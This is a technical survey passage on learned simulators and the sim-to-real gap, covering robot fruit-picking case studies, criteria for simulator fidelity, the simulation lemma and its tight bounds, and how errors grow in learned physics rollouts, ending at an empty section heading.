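# Learned Simulators and the Sim-to-Real Gap: How Simulated Dynamics Depart from Reality and What This Means for Agent Safety

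## What learned simulators are and where the gap to reality comes from

A simulator is a program that takes the state of a system and an action, and returns what happens next. Engineers have traditionally written a simulator's rules by hand, usually from the equations of physics. A learned simulator instead uses a machine-learning model fitted to data. Researchers also call it a surrogate, because it stands in for something slower, more expensive or more dangerous to run. Developers use both kinds of simulator to train and test agents, which are programs that choose actions, before those agents control a robot, a car or a computer account.

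No simulator exactly reproduces the system it models. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between simulated and real results, either in outcomes (such as where an object ends up) or in an agent's performance (such as how often it completes its task). Much of what a developer knows about an agent before release comes from simulation, so an error in the simulator can mislead the developer about what the agent will do.

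### The agent setting

A strawberry-picking robot illustrates the terms. Williams and Polydoros (2025), in *Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning for Fruit Harvesting*, trained a robot arm in simulation to grasp the stem of one ripe berry hanging among unripe ones, then ran the same controller on a real arm in a laboratory.

The state is everything that determines what can happen next: the angles and speeds of the arm's joints, and the position and motion of every berry and stem. The agent receives only an observation, which here consists of pictures from two cameras on the wrist, together with the position, orientation and speed of the gripper and how far its fingers are open. An action is a list of seven numbers: three to shift the gripper, three to turn it and one to open or close it. The arm receives a new action twenty times a second. The transition function, written $T(s' \mid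 s, a)$, gives the probability that state $s$ and action $a$ lead to the next state $s'$. Physics determines this function in the laboratory, and a simulator approximates it.

The reward is a number that scores each step. In the strawberry task, touching the target stem with both fingers earns 8 points, closeness to the picking point earns up to 4, and leaving the green berries where they hung earns up to 1, while large or abrupt movements cost points. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions from what it observes, in this case a neural network. The value of a policy $\pi$ is the total reward one can expect it to collect, with later rewards discounted:

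$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right], \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1$$

With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, for instance, a reward 100 steps (five seconds) away counts a little over a third as much as an immediate one. Training adjusts the network to raise $J$. A rollout is a simulated sequence in which each predicted state becomes the input to the next prediction. A picking attempt lasts up to 300 steps, so the last prediction in a 300-step rollout depends on 299 earlier ones.

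Training a berry-picking arm in simulation spares the developer from rehanging the berries after every attempt and repairing what an untrained arm breaks. It also lets the developer vary the lighting and layout at will. Simulation was slower, however. Two million training steps took 48 hours on one graphics processor, while a real arm would complete the same number in about 28 hours.

### Hand-written and learned simulators

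MuJoCo, the physics engine that Williams and Polydoros used, is a hand-written simulator. Its programmers specified how rigid bodies move and collide. The user supplies measured or guessed shapes, masses and friction coefficients, and a numerical method advances the state in small time steps. Each part can be wrong. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) covers them in turn, including how real links bend, friction changes with speed, joints loosen with wear, and a coarse time step adds its own errors. An engineer who suspects that one part is wrong can at least find it in the program and change it.

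A learned simulator has no such list of ingredients. Its developer collects recorded transitions, each made up of a state, an action and the state that followed, and adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of a neural network until its predictions match the records as closely as possible. When the thing to copy is an agent's environment, researchers call the result a world model. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, write it as

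$$p_\theta(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t)$$

which means that the model takes the current state and action and yields the next state, the next observation $o_{t+1}$ and the reward. The state in this formula need not be a physical quantity. Often it is a compressed summary that the network infers from past observations and actions. In 2018, as Zidan and colleagues recount, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber showed that an agent could train entirely inside simulations that such a network generated. DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero later used a learned model that predicts only the quantities its planning needs.

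Fitting a simulator to data can make it faster than a hand-written one, or make it possible to simulate a system whose equations nobody can write. But its predictions have no support beyond the data. If no recording shows a stem snapping, training doesn't correct the network's prediction for that case, whereas a hand-written simulator with a breaking strength in its equations covers it without a recording. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a simulator for fast drones that combines the two approaches, using a hand-written aerodynamic model to compute most of the force and a neural network to compute the rest.

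Learned simulators come in several kinds, of which four are common:

- A learned physics solver predicts how a flow, a flame or a stressed part evolves; many are neural operators, which *PhysGuard* (2026) describes as networks that map, for example, an initial condition to the solution of a differential equation.
- A learned force field predicts the forces between atoms after a fit to quantum-mechanical calculations, which, according to *Pre-training, fine-tuning, and distillation (PFD)* (2025), opens up larger systems and longer time spans than those calculations can handle directly.
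- A video world model, such as DeepMind's Genie, generates the next pictures of a scene in response to an agent's actions.
- A language model can play an environment by writing the reply that a tool, a website or a user would have returned to the agent.

### Two gaps in series

Suppose a developer finds MuJoCo too slow and fits a network to a few million of its transitions. The network now copies MuJoCo, and MuJoCo copies the world. The term reference dynamics denotes the behaviour that a learned simulator has the job of copying, and here that is the behaviour of another program. Write $m$ for the network's prediction of where a berry will hang after a push, $n$ for MuJoCo's answer and $r$ for the place where the berry really ends up. Then

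$$m - r = (m - n) + (n - r)$$

The surrogate-to-solver gap, $m - n$, is easy to measure because the developer can run the solver as often as necessary. Measuring the solver-to-reality gap, $n - r$, requires a laboratory. The two gaps may happen to cancel, but comparing the network with the solver does not reveal whether they do, and a network that matches the solver perfectly still has the full error $n - r$.

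Much published work on learned physics measures only $m - n$. *CALM-PDE* (2025), for example, both trains and tests its surrogates on data from numerical solvers. To measure what this practice misses, Hu, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded water flowing past cylinders and foils in a tunnel, and flames in a burner, for *RealPDEBench*, and ran conventional solvers at the same settings. They then trained the same network designs on solver data and, separately, on measurements, and tested both versions on held-out measurements. Training on measurements cut the relative error by 9% to 79%, depending on the physical system and the network. For a cylinder under active control, it cut the error of U-Net, a widely used design, from 13.6% to 5.6%.

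Some of that comes from the instruments rather than from bad physics in the solver. Camera noise affects the measurements, and the solver produces quantities that the instruments cannot record, so a network trained on measurements also benefits from learning the instruments' quirks. The experiment therefore measures the solver-to-reality gap that a user of the surrogate would encounter, which combines the effects of physics and instruments.

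The same is true in chemistry, where most learned force fields copy density functional theory (DFT), an approximate method for computing the energy of electrons. *UniFFBench* (2025) notes that evaluation may be circular, because developers fit a model to DFT results and then check it against other DFT results, while systematic tests against experiment under realistic conditions are almost absent. DFT also has several versions, called levels of theory, and *Errors that matter* (2026) introduces a set of models that each copy one level. When two of these models disagree about the same material, at most one can match experiment, however closely each copies its own level.

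A learned simulator fitted to recordings of the real system, such as a video model trained on camera footage, has only one gap because there is no solver between it and reality. Testing in a laboratory can add another. Williams and Polydoros ran their real trials on plastic strawberries with wire stems, held up by magnets, which leaves a further gap between their laboratory and a greenhouse.

### Four components of the gap

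Surveys classify the causes of the gap differently. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) sorts them into observation, action, transition and reward. Aljalbout and colleagues also include the design of the whole system, including how simulated episodes begin. Dividing the causes into dynamics, observation, distribution of situations and test of success covers most of both lists, if motor delays count as part of the dynamics.

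A simulator has an error in dynamics when the same action in the same state leads to a different next state than it would in reality. These errors often involve contact. To save computing time, simulators represent touching surfaces by a few points with simplified friction, which Aljalbout and colleagues link to real grasps that slip or become unstable. In the strawberry trials, the gripper sometimes narrowly missed the stem and knocked the berry aside, so the arm had to follow a swinging target. How the berry swings depends on the stem's stiffness and damping, and a simulator can easily get both wrong. Errors can also come from timing. The real gripper can take 0.6 seconds, or twelve control steps, to open or close. Williams and Polydoros included this delay in their simulation. Without it, a simulator would reward grasps that fail in reality because the stem moves away before the fingers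 close.

*Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) describes earlier work in which James and Johns trained a network in simulation to make a robot arm grasp and lift an object. The real arm moved towards the object but failed to grasp it. Faulty contact physics in the simulator would explain this, but so would an error in estimating distance from the camera image.

Such a misjudgement is an observation error, in which the physics may be right but the agent's input is wrong. Many simulated cameras omit lens flare, colour fringes and the distortion that a rolling shutter gives to moving objects. In a greenhouse, sunlight on a wet berry could wash out the colour difference between ripe and unripe fruit. Williams and Polydoros varied the lighting and camera positions during training. With no green berries in the way, their policy succeeded in 95% of real trials, despite a cluttered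 laboratory background that was absent from training.

The distribution of situations is the range of states an agent meets and how often it meets each of them. A simulator can predict every step correctly and still mislead if it presents the wrong mix of situations. Simulated episodes often begin from arrangements that no one could set up in reality, with objects at exact positions and preset speeds. If the simulator never places a leaf across a stem, the policy gets no practice with leaves. Researchers call a change between the situations a model was trained on and those it meets in use a distribution shift. Such a shift does not always hurt performance. Every training episode contained at least one green berry, yet the real trials with none gave the best result. With a learned simulator, the shift can affect the simulator as well as the policy. *SIMSHIFT* (Setinek, Galletti and colleagues,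 2025) tested surrogates for hot rolling, sheet metal forming, electric motors and heatsinks, and reports that such models often lose much of their accuracy on configurations outside their training data.

Simulated and real trials can also differ in how success is judged, even when everything else matches. In simulation, Williams and Polydoros counted an attempt as a success if both fingers touched the target stem, and no other, at any point in the episode. On the robot, a human operator judged success, and grasping a green stem counted as failure. An attempt that briefly gripped a green stem before the red one could therefore pass in simulation and fail in the laboratory, and Williams and Polydoros list this among the common failures. This complicates their most striking result, which is that real success fell from 95% with no green berries to 50% with five. Simulation showed no such decline,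 and its best score came with three. With 30 trials per setting, chance would shift a 50% success rate by roughly nine points either way, which is too little to explain the drop. Some of the drop may come from the stricter scoring, but it is impossible to tell how much without counts for each type of failure.

*Robotic Strawberry Harvesting with Robust Vision and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bashir, Chang and colleagues, 2026) has a wider mismatch of this sort. The simulator rewarded an arm for bringing its gripper to a commanded position and angle, but the simulated task did not include grasping or pulling. In a real greenhouse with 281 target berries, the arm reached the berry in 96.6% of attempts, grasped and pulled it in 91.3%, and completed the harvest in 84.3%. Success in simulation could at best predict the 96.6% reach rate. About 12 of the 16 percentage points lost were lost after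 the arm had reached the berry, and Bashir and colleagues suspect that their general-purpose soft gripper caused these later failures.

Aljalbout and colleagues use the term reality gap for differences between the simulated and real environments, and performance gap for the resulting difference in a policy's value, $|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|$. Neither gap determines the other. A simulator of modest fidelity, meaning one that only roughly matches its reference dynamics by some stated measure, can still produce a policy that works in reality if the policy does not depend on what the simulator gets wrong. A policy can also perform better in reality than in simulation, as the strawberry arm did when there was at most one green berry. A small performance gap does not show that a policy is good, because a policy that never moves the arm has almost no gap.

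### Three uses and what an error costs in each

When a developer trains a policy in a simulator, the simulator's errors shape the policy, because training reinforces whatever raises the reward, including behaviour that works only because of a modelling fault. If simulated fingers could hold a stem by passing partly through it, training might well settle on that grip. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that such policies can perform very well in simulation but endanger the robot and people nearby. If the developer tests the policy on real hardware in a safe setting before release, they may lose no more than a training run.

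Testing in a simulator removes that safeguard when the simulated test is the last check. An error in the simulator can then lead testers to pass an unsafe policy or reject a sound one. Anyone who relied on the simulated strawberry trials alone would have concluded that crowded clusters pose no special difficulty. The risk grows when the same simulator is used for both training and testing, because a policy that scores well in training because of a fault will score well in the test for the same reason. How accurate the simulator must be depends on the claim being tested. It only has to rank two policies correctly to show which is better, but its damage rate must be accurate to support a claim that the arm damages fewer than one berry in a thousand.

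In planning, the agent uses the simulator while it works. Before each action, it runs rollouts for several candidate sequences, picks the one with the highest predicted reward, carries out its first action and starts again from the new observation. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team of Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) notes that a video generator can produce very realistic futures and still be unreliable for control, because it fails to track hidden state or the effects of an action. A planning error usually leads to only one poor action, because the next camera image shows that the berry is not where the rollout placed it, and the agent can plan again from there. That correction comes too late if the action has already crushed the fruit or struck a worker's hand.

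## What it means for a simulator to be faithful

A simulator's fidelity depends on what one compares. Suppose one simulator of the strawberry arm renders every leaf in the background correctly but lets the berries swing too freely, while another gets the swing right but shows a blank background. The first matches real camera images more closely, but the second probably comes closer to the real arm's picking success.

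*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) orders four criteria of fidelity from strictest to loosest. Each compares the simulator's transition function $\hat T$ with the reference dynamics $T$. The reward function is the same in both, so only the simulator's dynamics can be wrong.

### Four criteria

Trajectory matching is the strictest. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions in an episode, and each policy makes some trajectories likelier than others. A simulator meets the criterion if every policy of interest produces nearly the same distribution of trajectories in it as in reality, over some number of steps $H$:

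$$\sup_{\pi}\; D\big(P^{\pi}_{T}(\tau),\; P^{\pi}_{\hat T}(\tau)\big) \le \epsilon$$

Here $\tau$ is a trajectory of length $H$, $P^{\pi}_{T}$ is its distribution under policy $\pi$ and dynamics $T$, $D$ measures the distance between two distributions, and sup denotes the largest such distance over policies. The formula contains no reward, so a simulator that satisfies it gives roughly the right total reward for whatever reward function a developer chooses later. This is the ideal behind the term digital twin, a simulation that an outside observer could not tell from the original. Dann and colleagues consider this ideal infeasible when the set of states is large or continuous, as it is for nearly every robot.

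One-step matching concerns single transitions. Given a state and an action, the simulated distribution of next states should be close to the real one. Since nobody can check every combination, the usual measure is an average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mu}\Big[D\big(T(\cdot\mid s,a),\; \hat T(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\Big]$$

The weights $\mu$ determine how much each state-action pair counts. They may be the frequencies with which some policy visits each pair (the policy's occupancy) or the frequencies in the recorded data. Developers usually train a learned simulator by minimising a loss of this kind, using the frequencies in the recorded data as weights.

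Policy-value matching disregards individual predictions. It requires only that the total reward come out right, to within $\epsilon$, for every policy in some class:

$$\big|J_{\text{real}}(\pi) - J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)\big| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for all } \pi$$

This is the performance gap of the previous section, except that it has to stay small for every policy a developer might consider.

Optimal-value matching, the loosest criterion, compares only the value of the best policy in reality with the value of the best policy in the simulator.

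Under some conditions, each criterion implies the next looser one. If trajectories match for every policy, then single transitions match wherever some policy goes reasonably often. If single transitions match closely enough at every state and action, then every policy has nearly the right value. If every policy's value is right to within $\epsilon$, so is the highest of them. The reverse implications generally fail, though one-step errors that are small everywhere do keep trajectories close for a limited time. Trajectory matching and one-step matching therefore differ mainly in places that policies or data rarely reach.

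The weakness of optimal-value matching shows up in a multi-armed bandit, where an agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines, or arms, with different average payouts. Suppose arm A really pays 10 on average and arm B pays 2. A simulator that gives A its correct 10 passes the test whether it puts B at 9 or at minus 1,000, because B does not affect the best achievable value. If B's payout later rises to 12, the agent cannot learn from the simulator that it should switch. Dann and colleagues point out that two environments can even have the same best value without sharing any near-optimal policy. For example, if a simulator swaps the two payouts, its best value is still 10, but an agent trained in it will choose B, which really pays 2.

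Under policy-value matching, every policy's value in the simulator is within $\epsilon$ of its real value. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows why this limits the loss from choosing a policy in simulation. The policy that is best in the simulator scores at least as well there as the policy that is best in reality, and moving either one to reality changes its score by at most $\epsilon$. The chosen policy therefore falls short of the real optimum by at most $2\epsilon$. By the same reasoning, the simulator ranks two policies correctly whenever their real values differ by more than $2\epsilon$.

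### What a simulator can leave out

Dann and colleagues illustrate the difference between predicting observations and predicting value with a television that plays static in the background. Nobody can predict static pixel by pixel, and a simulator that leaves it out gets part of every camera image wrong, so it does poorly on trajectory matching. But the static affects neither the robot's movements nor its reward. Every policy has the same value with or without it, so leaving it out causes no error under policy-value matching.

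Leaving out the static can even help a simulator predict the movements that matter. If the simulator has limited capacity and returns a single prediction for each next image, fitting it to all the data may use much of that capacity on the static, for which the best single prediction is an average grey, and distort those movements.

The example assumes that the policy ignores the static. A neural network that works from raw camera images may well react to a flicker that is irrelevant to its task, and the policy's value would then differ between the two cases. A developer therefore needs to know something about the policy as well as the task before leaving a detail out of the simulator.

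Physical detail can also be unnecessary. *Reticulating Splines* (Recht, 2026) describes a paper on autonomous driving in which a simple, inaccurate kinematic model of a car did as well as a more accurate dynamic one. A kinematic model computes the car's path from its speed and steering angle, while a dynamic model also includes forces such as those on the tyres. Recht's explanation is that a complicated system often looks simple to anyone who can influence and observe only a few of its variables. For instance, many complicated circuits behave like a plain resistor from the outside. The kinematic model would probably still fail on ice, where the tyres slip and the steering angle no longer determines the path.

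Recht also warns of the opposite case, where two systems that behave nearly identically can perform completely differently once a controller acts on them in a feedback loop. A model has to be "perfect in exactly the right places", and it is usually impossible to know those places in advance. He says no one knows how accurate a simulator needs to be in general.

Recordings of a running robot may not even determine its dynamics. An expensive robot always runs with its low-level controllers switched on, to protect itself and the people around it, and Recht notes that this makes some errors invisible. The simplest version has one variable. Let $x$ be a joint's deviation from its target and $u$ the controller's push, with

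$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + b\,u_t, \qquad u_t = k\,x_t$$

The recordings then determine only the sum $a + bk$. Suppose that in reality $a = 1$ and $b = 1$, and that the controller uses $k = -0.5$, so the deviation halves at every step. A simulator with $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.2$ also halves it at every step and therefore reproduces every recording. Suppose the developer then uses that simulator to design a stronger controller with $k = -2.5$. This controller looks excellent in the simulator, where the deviation shrinks to a tenth at each step. On the real joint, $a + bk$ is $-1.5$, so the joint overshoots and the deviation grows by half at each step. A simulator can match every trajectory of one policy and still be dangerously wrong about another, which is why the criteria above refer to all policies of interest.

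Some uses need very little fidelity. *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL* (2025) defends rough simulators for debugging learning algorithms. Getting a first version to work often takes weeks or months of trial and error, which few people would want to do on a slow real system. Testing in a rough simulator can rule out hopeless options, though success there doesn't guarantee success on the real system.

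### How one-step errors add up

Developers usually care about policy values, but one-step errors are easier to measure. The simulation lemma connects the two. According to Lobel and Parr, Kearns and Singh introduced it in 2002 in work on how agents explore.

The lemma requires a measure of one-step error, usually total variation, which is the share of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. If a real arm breaks with probability 1% and otherwise keeps working, while the simulated arm always keeps working, the total variation between the two distributions is 0.01.

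Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and $R$ at each step, and that the total variation between $T$ and $\hat T$ is at most $e$ for every state and action. Let $V(s)$ be the value of following some fixed policy from state $s$ in reality, and $\hat V(s)$ its value in the simulator. Then, for every policy and every state,

$$\big|V(s) - \hat V(s)\big| \le \frac{\gamma\, e\, R}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The derivation takes five steps.

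1. The value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the system goes next. With the policy choosing the actions, $V(s) = r(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'\mid s)\,V(s')$. The same equation holds for $\hat V$ with $\hat T$ in place of $T$.
2. Subtract the second equation from the first. The rewards cancel, and adding and subtracting $\gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'\mid s)\,\hat V(s')$ leaves

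$$V(s) - \hat V(s) = \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'\mid s)\big[V(s') - \hat V(s')\big] + \gamma \sum_{s'} \big[T(s'\mid s) - \hat T(s'\mid s)\big]\hat V(s')$$

3. The last sum is the cost of one wrong prediction. A value cannot be lower than 0 or higher than $R/(1-\gamma)$, which is what an agent would get by earning $R$ forever. Moving a share $e$ of the probability from one state to another therefore changes the expected value by at most $eR/(1-\gamma)$.
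4. The other sum is the error carried back from the next state. If $\Delta$ is the largest gap between $V$ and $\hat V$ at any state, this term is at most $\gamma\Delta$.
5. Together, $\Delta \le \gamma\Delta + \gamma e R/(1-\gamma)$. Solving for $\Delta$ gives the lemma.

One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from how much a single wrong prediction can affect the return, and the other from the number of steps at which the simulator can make one.

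With $\gamma = 0.99$, $e = 0.01$ and $R = 1$, the bound is $0.0099/0.0001 = 99$, and the largest possible value is $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. The bound therefore excludes almost nothing, even though the simulator is right to within one percentage point at every step.

Part of this is slack in the proof. Step 3 charges for a fresh error at every step, as if the simulated and real systems were still together each time. Lobel and Parr observe that the argument soon misplaces more than all of the probability there is. With $e = 0.01$, adding up the errors over 200 steps gives 200%. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap, meaning the probability that the simulated and real distributions still have in common. At least a fraction $1-e$ of it survives each step, so after 200 steps the overlap is at least $0.99^{200}$, or 13%. Summing over all steps gives a smaller bound:

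$$\big|V(s) - \hat V(s)\big| \le \frac{\gamma\, e\, R}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma e)}$$

Lobel and Parr prove that no smaller bound is possible. For $e = 0.01$ and $R = 1$, the two compare as follows.

| Discount factor | Largest possible value | Simulation lemma | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

When the agent looks only about ten steps ahead, the original lemma is nearly exact. At a discount factor of 0.999, which for the strawberry arm means looking about 50 seconds ahead, the lemma's bound is ten times the largest possible value and therefore uninformative. The exact figure, 91% of the range, is also too high to be reassuring. By either formula, guaranteeing a value to within 1 out of 100 at a discount factor of 0.99 requires a one-step error of about 0.0001 or less.

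### A failure that the simulator omits

The exact worst case arises in a very simple system. Lobel and Parr use two states, which one can think of as a working arm and a broken one. The working arm earns 1 at every step and the broken arm earns nothing, forever. In the simulator the arm never breaks, so its value is 100. In reality it breaks with probability 1% per step. Its value is then the reward now plus the discounted value of still working at the next step:

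$$V = 1 + 0.99 \times 0.99 \times V, \qquad \text{so} \quad V = \frac{1}{1 - 0.9801} \approx 50$$

The simulator predicts twice the true value, although each of its one-step predictions is off by only one percentage point. (Lobel and Parr put the failure in the approximate model, but the result holds either way.) The effect is just as clear without discounting. Over a 300-step picking attempt, an arm with this failure rate has only a 5% chance of finishing intact, but the simulator predicts that it always will.

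The error has such a large effect because the damage is irreversible. If the broken arm repaired itself at the next step, the same 1% error would lower the value by about 1. The average one-step error would be the same in both cases, because it measures how often predictions are wrong but not the consequences.

An error of the same size can do even more harm when the simulator is used for training. Suppose grip A never breaks the real arm and grip B breaks it with a probability just under 2% per step. The simulator estimates both risks at about 1%, with B very slightly safer, so each estimate is off by no more than a percentage point. An agent trained in this simulator chooses B and gets a real value of about 34, instead of the 100 it would have gotten with A.

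A developer who checks one-step accuracy would see little wrong with either simulator, because a prediction that the arm keeps working is correct 99% of the time. A simulator that returns only the most likely next state will never show the arm failing, since at every step the arm is more likely to keep working.

Average accuracy can also hide errors that are large but rare. Dann and colleagues warn that a model with 99% accuracy on average may fail on one crucial transition that a policy learns to visit repeatedly. Suppose 1% of the recorded transitions involve a gripper pressed against a support wire, and the simulator gets only those wrong. Its average accuracy is 99%, but it is wrong at every step for a policy that presses against the wire throughout the episode.

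Dann and colleagues express this mismatch as a coverage constant $\kappa$, the smallest number such that no policy of interest visits any state-action pair more than $\kappa$ times as often as it appears in the data. The guarantee on a policy's value loosens in proportion to $\kappa$ times the average error on the data. In the wire example, $\kappa$ is about 100 (with occupancies scaled to sum to one). If a policy visits a pair that is absent from the data, no finite $\kappa$ exists and the guarantee does not hold.

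In their experiments, they trained simulators of five standard control tasks on data that deliberately under-represented the regions with abrupt dynamics, such as joint limits and ground contact. They then tested the simulators uniformly over all states and actions. For a pendulum, the conventionally trained simulator had an error of 0.055 on average but 0.178 in the sensitive regions. A simulator trained against an adversarial policy had a higher average error (0.076) but less than half the error in the sensitive regions (0.081). Anyone choosing by average error would have picked the simulator that was less accurate where it mattered. The average was less misleading for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, where the conventional simulator's error was almost the same on average (0.232) and in the sensitive regions (0.235).

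Dann and colleagues recommend a practical compromise of measuring one-step error and weighting it by which states the relevant policies visit and how much each error changes the value. They also suggest reporting several measures, including the largest value gap over a set of policies held back from training. The weighting is difficult because some of the relevant policies don't exist yet, and the developer will train them in the simulator being evaluated.

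### Errors that experiments can remove

*Mind the Sim-to-Real Gap & Think Like a Scientist* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg et al., 2026) extends the simulation lemma to separate the simulator errors that more data from the real system can fix from those it cannot. It splits the simulator's error in value into a shift between calibration and deployment, which randomised experiments can identify, and a parametric residual, which no amount of further interaction can reduce.

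The joint with the hidden $a$ and $b$ shows roughly how the two parts differ. Its recordings mixed up the effects of the push and the deviation, because the controller always tied one to the other. If the operator applies random pushes, the two effects separate and the simulator can recover both numbers. The same experiment would reveal a change in $b$ caused by wear. But if the joint's friction depends on its speed in a way that no choice of $a$ and $b$ can reproduce, more data will only identify the best available pair, and removing the remaining mismatch requires a different model. A large neural network can represent a much wider range of dynamics and so tends to leave a smaller residual, but it needs data wherever its predictions have to be right.

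Which data the operator collects also matters. Parikh and colleagues divide the loss from using the policy that performs best in the simulator into a local part, on states that the current policy already visits, and a reachability part, on states that it does not. Passive learning, in which the operator only observes the current policy, does not reduce the reachability part to zero, however long it continues.

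A revised version of *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) uses the example of a retailer who orders stock with the help of a fitted demand model. When the store sells out, the retailer doesn't learn whether customers would have bought more. A model that estimates each action's outcome separately keeps its old estimate for a larger order indefinitely, a property Parikh and colleagues call lock-in. If demand for the larger order improves by a fixed amount each month, the monthly loss grows steadily and the total loss grows with the square of the time elapsed.

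Finding out requires trying an action that the simulator predicts will do worse, and if the world hasn't changed, it usually does. Parikh and colleagues therefore propose limited randomized experiments, run on a sample of units for a fixed period, with a cap on the expected loss. But the operator has to compute the cap in the simulator, so the real loss can exceed it by an amount that grows with the simulator's errors for the actions on trial. A store may be left with some unsold stock, while a robot arm could be destroyed if its simulator omits a way it can break.

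In simulated tests on a fleet of vending machines, no strategy for collecting data beat the original policy by more than a few percent when stocking mistakes were cheap. When mistakes were expensive and demand had shifted at many machines, the experimenting strategies did best in most scenarios. But even a randomised experiment yields information only about combinations of state and action that some unit reaches, so changes elsewhere do not show up in the data.

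## How learned physics departs from true physics

The simulation lemma concerns the value of a policy, but physicists and engineers more often want to predict the state itself, such as tomorrow's temperature or the arrangement of atoms in a crystal. A learned simulator predicts that state through a rollout, so every prediction after the first starts from a state that contains earlier errors.

### How errors grow in a rollout

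Let $u_n$ be the true state after $n$ steps and $\hat u_n$ the simulated one, with $e_n$ the distance between them. The reference dynamics $S$ advance the true state, and the surrogate $f$ advances the simulated one. To compare the two after one more step, insert the state that the surrogate would have predicted from the true state:

$$e_{n+1} = \|f(\hat u_n) - S(u_n)\| \le \|f(\hat u_n) - f(u_n)\| + \|f(u_n) - S(u_n)\| \le L\,e_n + \epsilon$$

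Here $\epsilon$ is the largest one-step error on true states, and $L$ is the most by which one step of the surrogate can multiply the distance between two states. The new error is therefore at most $L$ times the old error plus the one-step error. If the rollout starts from the exact state, then after $n$ steps

$$e_n \le \epsilon\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{n-1}) = \epsilon\,\frac{L^n - 1}{L - 1}$$

or simply $n\epsilon$ when $L = 1$.

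If the one-step error is 0.001 and the rollout has 50 steps, the bound is 0.05 for $L = 1$, because the errors only add up. For $L = 1.1$ the bound is 1.16, and an error that large would make the prediction useless if the states have a size of about 1. For $L = 0.9$ old errors shrink at each step, so the total stays below 0.01 however long the rollout runs.

When $L$ is above 1, early errors contribute most to the total. At $L = 1.1$, the first error has grown to 0.107 by step 50, while the last ten errors add up to 0.016. Halving the one-step error halves the total, which delays any given level of error by only about seven steps. Lowering $L$ to 1.05 instead cuts the total from 1.16 to 0.21.

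In *Small Models, Strong Priors*, Sankaran, Wang and Perdikaris (2026) trained networks of 1 to 10 million parameters on eight physical systems and compared them with models 100 to 1,000 times larger. The average rank of their 9.5-million-parameter design worsened from 1.94 on single steps to 3.00 over steps 21 to 60. It kept its lead on an acoustic problem, where small errors do not multiply, but its rollouts diverged on Rayleigh–Bénard convection, in which a fluid moves because it is warmer below than above.

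### Chaos, and growth that the model adds

In a chaotic system, nearby states separate exponentially until they are about as different as two states picked at random. The leading Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$ sets the rate, with a tiny separation growing by a factor of about $e^{\lambda t}$ over a time $t$. A surrogate that copied the dynamics perfectly would copy this growth too. Sankaran and colleagues point out that $L$ therefore cannot fall below $e^{\lambda \Delta t}$ for a step of length $\Delta t$ without making the surrogate wrong in another way.

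*Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs* (Duraisamy, 2026) gives Lyapunov exponents of 0.2 to 0.4 per day for atmospheric models. At 0.3, a one-day step has an $L$ of at least 1.35, and a small initial error grows by a factor of about 20 in ten days. Shorter steps do not slow this growth, because four six-hour steps at 1.08 each multiply the error by the same amount per day. A ten-day forecast covers only a few Lyapunov times (one Lyapunov time is $1/\lambda$). One operating period of a rotating detonation engine, in which a combustion wave circles a ring-shaped chamber, covers 10,000 to 100,000, so nobody can predict the engine's exact state that far ahead.

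The flow's statistics remain predictable. A surrogate can reproduce the average wind and the mix of large and small eddies without predicting where any particular eddy will be. Duraisamy complains that benchmarks often present this statistical accuracy as forecasting. It is enough for a designer who wants the average load on a wing, but not for a controller that has to react to the next gust.

Chaos can also be wrongly blamed for a surrogate's failures. In *Staying on the Attractor*, Dai, Mitra and colleagues (2026) tested whether it explains the failures of surrogates for three-dimensional turbulence, using as their reference a numerical solver that resolves every scale of the motion. An ordinary surrogate, trained to predict one step, failed after 21 steps, or about one turnover time (roughly how long a large eddy takes to turn over). Over that time, chaos would turn a 5% discrepancy into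 only about 14%. Two solver runs that began 5% apart stayed recognisably similar for around six turnover times.

To locate the extra growth, Dai and colleagues disturbed a state by 0.1%, advanced the original and the disturbed copy by one step, and measured how far apart they ended up. They did this with both the solver and the surrogate. A factor above 1 means the disturbance grew.

| Disturbance | Solver | Surrogate |
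|---|---|---|
| Random noise, mostly at small scales | 0.417 | 1.04 |
| Shaped like the surrogate's own error | 0.94 | 1.06 |
| Fastest-growing one found for each | 1.036 | 2.86 |

In the real flow, viscosity removes more than half of the noise in a single step, whereas the surrogate carries it into the next step. The disturbance that the surrogate amplifies most is almost unrelated to the one that the real flow amplifies most, so the instability comes from the network rather than from turbulence. It arises because the training data contain only states that the flow visits, which physicists call its attractor, so the network has no examples of how states slightly off the attractor should evolve.

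Across seven versions of the surrogate, those with larger worst-case amplification tended to fail sooner (rank correlation −0.93), though seven cases are too few to establish a general rule. One-step accuracy did not predict how long a version lasted, and the version that lasted longest had the highest one-step loss.

### Fine detail is learned last and worst

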